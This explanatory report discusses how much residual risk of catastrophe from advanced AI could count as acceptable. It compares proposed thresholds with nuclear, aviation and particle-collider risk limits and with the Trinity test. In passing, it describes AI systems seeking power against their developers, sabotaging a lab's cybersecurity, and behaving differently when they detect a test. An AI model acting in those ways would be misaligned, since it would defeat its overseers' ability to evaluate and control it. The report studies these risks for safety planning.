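# How much remaining risk of catastrophe would make AI alignment good enough

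## What a threshold for remaining risk is, and why a plan needs one

In AI safety, a threshold for remaining risk is the highest probability of disaster that a developer or government will accept when it goes ahead with a more capable AI system, after taking all the precautions it plans to take. The disaster that researchers worry about most is an advanced system escaping human control. AI alignment is the attempt to prevent this by getting the system itself to pursue what its developers or users intend, and not to seek power against their wishes. Nobody can show that the probability of failure is zero, so anyone who plans to build such systems must either decide how much risk to accept or go ahead without deciding.

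The choice comes up when a developer decides whether to start a large training run, later whether to release the model, and whether to hand the model work that staff used to do, such as writing the code for the next model or guarding the company's own network. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call the decisions to train and to deploy "go/no-go decisions" and observe that a company which makes them necessarily accepts some risk. By deploying a system, for example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. Handing over work adds a different risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, notes that AIs can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they already do most of the security work. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues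 (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and the public knows far less about how they decide on such internal uses than about how they decide on release.

A company that publishes no limit on risk still has one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, faults one company for leaving its risk tolerance vague when "they nonetheless will operate with one". If a company's own experts put the risk of a release at 2% and it releases anyway, it has shown that it will accept a risk of at least 2%, regardless of its published policy. Koessler and colleagues give a practical reason to set the limit beforehand: once a company has a risk estimate and a product ready to release, it has a strong incentive to find the estimate acceptable.

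Declining to proceed also has drawbacks. Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for an outcome in which people avoid losing control of AI but give up its main benefits, and he would accept that outcome if necessary. But those benefits may include the help of a safe and very capable AI in making later systems safe. So a plan to stop "until alignment is good enough" needs some account of what "good enough" means, or people will not know when to resume.

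### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Catastrophe here means human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI, unless a source defines it otherwise. Carlsmith uses loss of control to mean that AIs seeking power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. This could happen even if many such AIs had different aims and competed with one another.

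Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. Safety engineers distinguish a system's inherent risk, before any safeguards, from the residual risk that remains with safeguards in place. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on autonomous robots, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) take their definition of residual risk from the US standards institute NIST and clarify that the term refers to the potential for harm before anything has gone wrong, not the damage left after an accident. In this report, residual risk means the probability of catastrophe that remains after all safety measures.

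An acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether a risk may be taken, and it need not contain a number. The long-established criterion ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Other criteria depend on whether the operator uses the best available technology, or on whether the people exposed have consented. Van Lier and colleagues propose a criterion for robots that learn in open-ended ways. The remaining risk must have credible limits, somebody must be able to justify it publicly to those who bear it, and the judgement must stay open to revision. They deny that a low probability by itself makes a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Their requirement for revision is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to revise the judgement,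 so accepting that risk depends entirely on the judgement made beforehand.

A risk threshold is an acceptance criterion that sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they require extra safeguards. A developer might set one at the point where a model could give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are attractive because a developer can test what a model is able to do much more reliably than it can estimate how many people the model will harm. But risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society has prepared for them. A developer that sets a capability threshold is therefore also judging how much risk is acceptable, and it may never have written that judgement down.

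A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals that would require a developer to make a safety case that the probability of catastrophe lies below an acceptable level for as long as the system is in use. Such an argument needs a defined acceptable level, which the safety case format does not provide.

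### Estimate, limit and decision rule

Much confusion about acceptable risk comes from failing to distinguish an estimate of risk, a limit on risk, and a rule for what to do when the estimate reaches the limit. Suppose a developer's experts put the probability of losing control of the next model at 0.5%. This estimate is a claim about the world that may be right or wrong. Suppose too that the company will accept no more than 0.1%. Evidence about the model cannot settle where this limit should be, because that depends on what people are willing to risk and for what. The rule determines what the company does when the estimate is above the limit, which might be to abandon the model, add safeguards and estimate again, or refer the matter to its board or a regulator.

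In risk management, risk analysis produces the estimate and risk evaluation compares it with the limit. Many industries set two limits instead of one. An operator may not proceed at all if the risk is above the upper limit, may proceed without further measures if it is below the lower one, and must reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) if it is in between. The comparison determines the decision under a strict rule, but under a loose rule it is one of several things that decision-makers weigh. Koessler and colleagues favour a loose rule for AI while risk estimates remain so unreliable. They acknowledge that a strict rule also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, which it has room to do where estimates rest on judgement.

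Keeping the three apart makes it easier to interpret a quoted number. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. This is an estimate of the risk given that level of effort. People who accept it could still disagree about whether 7% is low enough to proceed or too high for anyone to build the AI at all.

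### What a bare percentage leaves out

"We will accept a 1% risk" is not yet a threshold, first because it doesn't specify the event. A limit on human extinction covers less than a limit on all loss of control, and Carlsmith's definition leaves out cases in which people voluntarily hand power to AIs, which someone else might want to count. A limit on a broader event must be higher to require the same degree of safety. American regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. When they merged these into one limit, they made it about three times as high as each separate limit had been, and the overall standard barely changed.

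The figure also needs a period and a unit. Regulators state limits per flight-hour for aircraft and per reactor-year for nuclear plants, so a number taken from one would mean something different in the other. Koessler and colleagues consider twelve months for AI, which would suit the business calendar, but they note that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside that period. The unit matters even more for superintelligence, because a limit of one per cent could apply to each year, each model or a whole development programme, and these would allow very different amounts of total risk.

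A threshold also depends on the baseline against which risk is measured. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count the marginal risk, meaning the risk the system adds. Where AI creates a new danger, as with systems that go rogue, Koessler and colleagues see less reason to depart from total risk. Developers may still prefer a baseline that includes their competitors' systems, which can make almost any single release look harmless. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues add that if every developer uses a baseline that keeps moving, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

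Finally, a probability of this kind depends on what the person estimating it knows. Airlines have long records of component failures, but nobody has a record of superintelligences, so the estimate has to come from risk models and expert judgement. An engineer who has read an AI model's test results might say 1% where a well-informed outsider says 5%, and both could be reasoning properly. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. A usable threshold has to specify whose estimate counts, and on what evidence.

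The difference between a risk per model and a risk per programme is easy to underrate. Take a developer that accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of ten successive model generations. The probability of getting safely through one generation is 0.99, and through all ten it is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. The programme risk is the remainder:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

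To keep the risk from the whole programme to 1%, a developer would have to keep the risk from each generation to about 0.1%. If each generation carried a 1% risk, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass one half at the sixty-ninth generation.

The calculation assumes that each 1% is the risk of that generation given that all the earlier ones went well, which may not be true. If the 1% in every generation came from the same possible flaw in the developer's methods, one that would show up at once, then surviving the first generation would be good evidence that the flaw was absent, and the total could stay close to 1%. The total can never exceed 10%, the sum of the ten figures. It also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk halves with each generation, starting from 1%, the programme risk stays below 2% however long the programme runs. But a developer could report a lower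 risk with every model and still be certain to cause a catastrophe eventually if the programme never ended. This would happen if the risk fell more slowly, from 1% to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter and so on, because the sum of those figures has no limit.

Repetition matters within a single generation too. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a very small failure rate still produces many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that one failure can spread if the system can copy itself. Few of these failures would be catastrophes, but a small chance of catastrophe in each use adds up in the same way. Developers' frameworks are not designed to add up risk like this. Ziosi and colleagues find that they mostly judge one kind of risk at a time, and that criteria for combining even a single model's risks into an overall verdict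 are often absent or left implicit.

### Two meanings of "solved"

Some people use "solved" to mean that a line has been crossed. Großmann finds this reading in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Carlsmith also draws a line, counting the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw on those agents' main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have not lost control. His line is lower than some others, since crossing it neither guarantees that control will last nor requires AIs whose values match everything humans would endorse on full reflection. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, uses the same vocabulary in his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that the problem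 increasingly looks solvable. On this reading, the remaining risk is the chance that whoever declares the line crossed is mistaken, plus any danger that the chosen definition of "solved" leaves out.

Others treat alignment as a risk that keeps falling as people work on it. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as saying that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes progress as a curve. It says that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes that come with their abilities. Großmann doubts that alignment can be solved at all, and regards AI safety as a task that continues for as long as the systems and the society around them keep changing. On this reading, alignment never reaches a point where it counts as solved,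 so developers have to choose how much risk to accept before going ahead, and each new model can reopen that choice.

Regulators, wartime physicists, AI developers and their critics, economists and governments have all had to consider how much remaining risk is acceptable. Some named a number, some used another test instead, and some declined to name a number.

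## The numbers used for nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators put numbers on acceptable risk long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Critics of AI developers cite those numbers because many estimates of the risk from AI are thousands of times higher. How much the comparison proves depends on how regulators chose the numbers and how they know a plant or aircraft meets them.

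### The American safety goals

For roughly two decades American regulators licensed civil reactors without deciding how much risk was acceptable. The law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. No method for estimating the risk from an ordinary power reactor existed until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025. Regulators relied instead on cautious design assumptions and several layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth.

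The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed this. Within weeks, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical safety goals. A presidential commission also told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. After several drafts and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted a policy in 1986 that it has not changed since.

The policy states that nuclear power should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals, and gives two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Guidance for newer reactor designs gives the limits in absolute terms: 5 in 10 million a year for prompt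 death and 2 in a million a year for cancer.

The NRC chose the 0.1% figure by judgement. It reasoned that at that level people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Other experts had proposed very different figures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed person, while Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute wanted designers to aim for 1 in 100 million.

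Since nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million at a single plant, engineers work with the frequency of accidents that could lead to deaths. The best-known figure is a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on severe damage to the reactor core. The advisory committee proposed this limit in 1980, and the NRC dropped it from the 1986 policy, then endorsed it in 1990 as a useful benchmark. The NRC did not derive it from the 0.1% goals.

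The policy also suggested that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". NRC staff tried for years to define it but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. In 1997 they proposed a limit of one in 100,000 reactor-years for large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. They chose that figure so that a plant meeting it would also meet the goal for prompt deaths.

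In 1990, the NRC decided to use these goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. It does not use them to license individual plants, because it decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for that. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds in a similarly indirect way, mainly to help choose their capability thresholds.

The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material when it drafted the goals, because it had no basis for measuring those risks. This omission makes the goals harder to apply to AI, since a misaligned system working against its operators is more like a saboteur than a faulty pump.

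### The British limits and ALARP

Britain's figures came out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and issued a revision, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992.

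HSE started from the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, which was about 1 in 1,000 a year. This was roughly the risk for coalface miners, offshore oil workers and roofers. HSE took it as the limit for workers, and judged that no member of the public should bear more than a tenth of it from any one large plant. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 a year happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE set a lower line at 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home, because people do not change their ordinary behaviour to avoid a risk that small.

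A later inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed a stricter public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry generally but adopted the stricter figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could achieve it. So the figures reflect what engineers could build as well as what the public would tolerate.

Between the upper and lower limits, British law applies the ALARP rule, so an operator may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a new safety system would prevent harm worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the operator to spend up to £1 million on it, whereas ALARP can require several times as much. The required effort is greatest just below the upper limit and shrinks as the risk falls. Near the lower limit, it may not be worth spending anything. Above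 the upper limit, the operator must comply regardless of cost, even if that would put it out of business.

HSE calls a risk in the middle region "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk to secure a benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will keep reducing it where possible. An AI developer held to this standard could not stop work on safety once its risk estimate fell below the upper limit. It would have to show that the cost of any further precautions it rejected was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

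HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over as Britain's nuclear regulator, still describes the tolerability of risk as "at the heart of our framework".

### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation's best-known figure comes from guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988. Koessler and colleagues report that, under this guidance, "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit covers only failures of the aircraft's own systems, so it is not a forecast of how often airliners crash. It also applies to each failure condition separately. An airliner with a hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined risk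 of about one in ten million per flight-hour.

Someone who flies fifty hours a year runs a yearly risk of 1 in 20 million from one such failure condition. An AI system that ran all year at the same risk of one in a billion per hour would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000, because a year has 8,760 hours. That is close to the British benchmark for a new nuclear station.

### How operators argue that they meet a limit

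Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor by modelling how it could fail. They list the faults that could start an accident and trace which combinations of further failures would let it continue. A common tool is the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a bad outcome to the component failures that could cause it. They take failure rates for pumps, valves and switches from operating records. They then calculate how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind might carry it and what dose a person nearby would receive. Finally, they add up the risk from every significant cause.

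Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start once in every hundred attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the probability of losing all cooling in a given year is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, that disables both pumps. The yearly probability rises to about 1 in 9,000, even though each pump still fails only once in every hundred attempts.

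HSE warned in 1992 that identical backups do not protect against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault. Engineers can instead use components that different teams designed independently. This works very well for simple devices but may reduce the risk only modestly when the task is complex. In software experiments, programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. AI developers who use one model to check another face the same difficulty if both models learned from much the same data.

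People can also defeat several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island the operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl the staff removed one safety device after another to run a test. HSE acknowledged that such misunderstandings were too rare for past records to show reliably how often they would happen at a particular plant. It had calculated the chance of a major release at about 1 in a million a year, then said the true figure might be up to ten times higher if it included such factors. By 1992, with better models, it put the chance well below 1 in 100,000.

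Regulators therefore treat the calculated risk as one piece of evidence among several. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new reactor design compares the calculated risks with official targets at the "broadly acceptable" level, and cites HSE guidance that meeting these targets can provide important support for the wider ALARP argument. HSE also weighs the quality of the operator's management, its procedures and its incident record.

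### What a clean record can prove

Experience can check these models directly only where failures are fairly common. Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without failing, and let p be its probability of failing in each trial. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, a statistician rules out every value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

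(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that a failure condition has a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour would therefore take three billion flight-hours without that failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340,000 years, and a test fleet of a thousand would need more than 340 years. The American benchmark for core damage is much less demanding, but confirming it by the same method would still take 30,000 reactor-years without a core-damage accident. A hundred reactors, roughly the number in the United States, would need 300 years.

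A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the probability of another s hours without failure after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). A system that has run perfectly for ten years therefore has only an even chance of running perfectly for the next ten. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

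Using redundancy to reduce the testing needed depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If they are, two flight-control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers can test a single channel to the one-in-100,000 standard in about 300,000 hours, or a year with 34 units. But confirming from tests alone that the channels almost never fail together would again take billions of hours. For complex software, a claim of one in a billion therefore has to rest on arguments about the design.

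The same arithmetic limits what AI developers can learn from use. If people held a billion conversations with a model and none led to a catastrophe, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the risk of about three in a billion per conversation. That would still allow about thirty catastrophes over the next ten billion conversations. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. This assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the next model has abilities that the tested one lacked.

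### AI risk in the regulators' units

A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.1%. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying this way would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE reported in 1992 that a British man of twenty had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from any cause. Adding a 1% extinction risk per decade would roughly double his chance of dying within a year.

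| Limit or benchmark for one person's risk | Per year | Over ten years | How much stricter than 1% over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% | the same |
| UK limit for the public, any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| UK benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| US goal for fatal cancer near a plant | 2 in a million | 0.002% | 500 times |
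| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1,000 times |
| US goal for prompt death near a plant | 5 in 10 million | 0.0005% | 2,000 times |

If Greenblatt's estimate of 7% referred to extinction over ten years, it would be about 1 in 140 a year, some seventy times the British limit for the public. This comparison works only for deaths. A permanent loss of control that left people alive might be nearly as bad, but limits on fatal accidents don't cover it.

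### Limits on societal risk

A limit on individual risk does not depend on whether deaths come one at a time or all together. If each of a million people faces a 1 in a million risk of death every year, that could mean that about one of them dies in a typical year, or that there is a 1 in a million chance each year of all of them dying at once.

HSE observed that people take deaths in a single disaster more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a disaster disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible. Regulators call the risk of such disasters societal risk. HSE said one could in principle measure it by adding up the human, financial and political harm from each possible accident and multiplying each total by the accident's probability. It conceded that this would mean putting values on things that are very hard to estimate or compare.

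A simpler method is to limit how often an accident may happen according to how many people it would kill. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed a limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year for each 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, which is about one large reactor. By itself, this limit would allow an accident killing 100 people once in 1,000 years, or one killing 10,000 people once in 100,000 years. The NRC's advisory committee wanted an accident's weight to rise faster than its death toll, so it proposed a risk-aversion factor of 1.2 for early deaths. If this factor is applied as an exponent, 1,000 deaths in one accident count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

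The NRC adopted neither proposal. Both of its numerical goals limit the risk to an average person near the plant, and the advisory committee pointed out that the cancer goal was not a societal limit, since it did not depend on how many people were affected. The American goals therefore provide no basis for deciding how much stricter a limit should be when an accident could kill everyone in a country or everyone in the world.

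The forum's proposal, extended to the world's eight billion people, would limit extinction risk to 1 in 80 billion a year, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. At that rate, the expected wait for extinction would be more than five times the age of the universe. Adding the committee's exponent lowers the limit to about 1 in 8 trillion a year. A 1% extinction risk over ten years exceeds the looser limit by a factor of 80 million. Neither limit counts people who have not yet been born.

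The calculation shows that 1 in 10,000 a year is a lenient standard for extinction, because that figure does not account for how many people would die at once. But such figures would not work as practical thresholds. They were meant for reactor accidents, and no evidence could show that an AI system met a limit of 1 in 80 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefits of AI and any dangers it might remove.

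### How far the comparison holds

The strongest reason to apply these limits to AI is that the public has not agreed to the risk. HSE observed that however much risk people accept for themselves, they demand that any extra risk others impose on them be very low. Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries about a 1 in 100 risk of death per year, but a climber who accepts this can still reasonably object to a far smaller risk from a nearby factory. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years would expose every child alive to the level of risk that HSE considered just tolerable for coalface miners, who were paid to take it.

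Nuclear regulators have also learned from accidents. The American goals followed Three Mile Island, and Fukushima in 2011 led the NRC to reconsider how it treats economic damage. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, which is a reason to demand more safety in advance than nuclear regulators did.

But strict limits do not always match the size of the danger. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". He points out that people wrongly think of airlines as dangerous compared with cars. If dread of radiation and plane crashes helped make the nuclear and aviation limits strict, copying those limits would bring the same bias to AI. This objection is weaker against the British upper limit, which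 HSE based on the risks of ordinary jobs and which equals the risk from traffic.

The benefits may also differ greatly. HSE's idea of tolerability depends on what people gain from the activity, and a nuclear plant supplies electricity that other plants could supply. The NRC's policy requires the risks of nuclear power to be comparable to or less than those of competing ways of generating electricity. Superintelligence might cure diseases that nothing else could. Whether this would justify a higher limit on risk depends on how one weighs the lives it might save against the chance that everyone dies. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate this tradeoff.

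The comparison is weakest in the quality of the estimates. Superintelligence has no failure records and none of the well-understood physics that lets a nuclear engineer combine component failures into a risk of 1 in a million. Reactor accidents also tend to develop slowly. HSE noted that automatic systems in modern designs could manage the first half-hour after a shutdown, giving operators time to think. Broad and Metz also question the AI estimates, contrasting airline scientists who assess crash risks with AI executives and researchers, many of whom believed, before the technology had shown much power, that AI could end humanity. That history is a reason to ask what evidence supports their percentages, though it doesn't show that the percentages are too high.

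Even in nuclear power, the accident record does not show that plants have met the limits. About 400 reactors have been operating worldwide at any given time since the late 1980s. If each had a yearly core-damage risk of 1 in 10,000, the world would see one such accident every 25 years on average. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened within 32 years. Three accidents are too few to establish a rate, and two of them happened outside the NRC's jurisdiction, but they don't suggest that reactors worldwide have done better than 1 in 10,000.

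The limits are worth keeping even when the estimates are poor. When nuclear engineers lack data, they are expected to choose cautious figures and add layers of protection. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most advanced AI still make comparatively limited use of established safety-engineering methods. AI is roughly where reactor safety was before 1975, when regulators licensed plants even though nobody could calculate the risk. But those regulators could require a containment building and a site away from large towns, so that an accident they had failed to foresee would harm fewer people. Nobody knows how to build a containment that would hold a superintelligence, and a remote site would not limit the damage if one escaped.

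## The Trinity test and the "Compton constant"

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Some of the physicists behind it had earlier asked whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. One of them, Arthur Compton, later said how high the probability of this would have had to be for him to stop. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, now wants AI companies to calculate a similar probability before they build superintelligence.

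### What the physicists calculated

The worry that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere arose in 1942. Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide fast enough to fuse. An atomic explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse some of these nuclei. If that energy made the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, discussed this with Compton, along with a similar fear about hydrogen in the oceans.

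Such a reaction spreads only if fusion heats the burning region faster than its electrons radiate heat away. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb makes the air. Hans Bethe (later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos), Emil Konopinski and others found that the loss was always greater.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report of August 1946. They found that the reaction could not sustain itself even if nitrogen fused more easily than anyone expected. They were less certain at the end, where they noted "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called for further work. They wrote the report a year after the test, so their reasoning may not exactly match what the physicists relied on in 1945. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a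 hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts in July. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood ruled out a spreading reaction in either the air or the oceans.

The Manhattan Project physicists were concerned mainly that the Trinity test might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that it would not. People often retell the story as if the physicists had gambled. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2026 that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran the test anyway.

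### What Compton told Pearl Buck

Compton's number comes from a 1959 feature by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if calculations had shown the chance of vaporising the Earth to be "more than approximately three in one million", but that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

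Later accounts have changed Buck's figure of three in a million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The same wording appears in a note accompanying Horgan's interview with Bethe, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and the error may have started there. Tegmark and his students give three in 100,000, which is ten times larger. Buck interviewed Compton, so three in a million is the version to use.

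However, the figure is Buck's paraphrase of what Compton recalled fourteen years after the test. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses, a method that does not produce a probability. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe had been a little more cautious soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

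Buck's passage contains both a limit and an estimate. The estimate falls just below the limit and has no known calculation behind it, so the limit is more believable as something Compton remembered deciding. He also told Buck that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so he presumably thought of three in a million as close to no risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. For each person, it is three times the yearly risk that British regulators later called broadly acceptable.

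The case for accepting any risk also changed before the test. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on in 1942 because German scientists might build a bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity.

### The collider reviews

Physicists faced a similar question in the 1990s, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide heavy nuclei at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself.

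The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can reach, without destroying it. This argument has a gap, because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might do nothing, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. One team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which would then explode. The team used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

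Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that bounds of this sort are "actually not small" given what is at stake. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in a billion a year means 12 expected deaths a year, 120 times what the American nuclear industry had proposed allowing for a large reactor. Kent also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had set the criteria for going ahead without professional risk managers or representatives of the public. His criticism concerns the risk the laboratory was prepared to accept. The actual risk could be far below the bound, and possibly zero.

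The cosmic-ray argument had another flaw. If colliding particles did destroy planets, the only people left to study the question would live on planets that happened to survive, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005 and corrected for it, which gave a more reassuring bound of below one in a trillion a year. But *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that by 2005 the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety argument.

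Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider, some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or the same process would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of one below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference.

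### The floor that a flawed argument sets

Ord and colleagues deny that any such figure is the probability of disaster. It is the probability if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if so. Then

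P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second product, which acts as a floor. If the report had calculated 10^−40 instead, the answer would still be 1 in 100,000.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. The Brookhaven strangelet calculation took about thirty steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Los Alamos itself made a serious mistake in 1954. Its physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The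 bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

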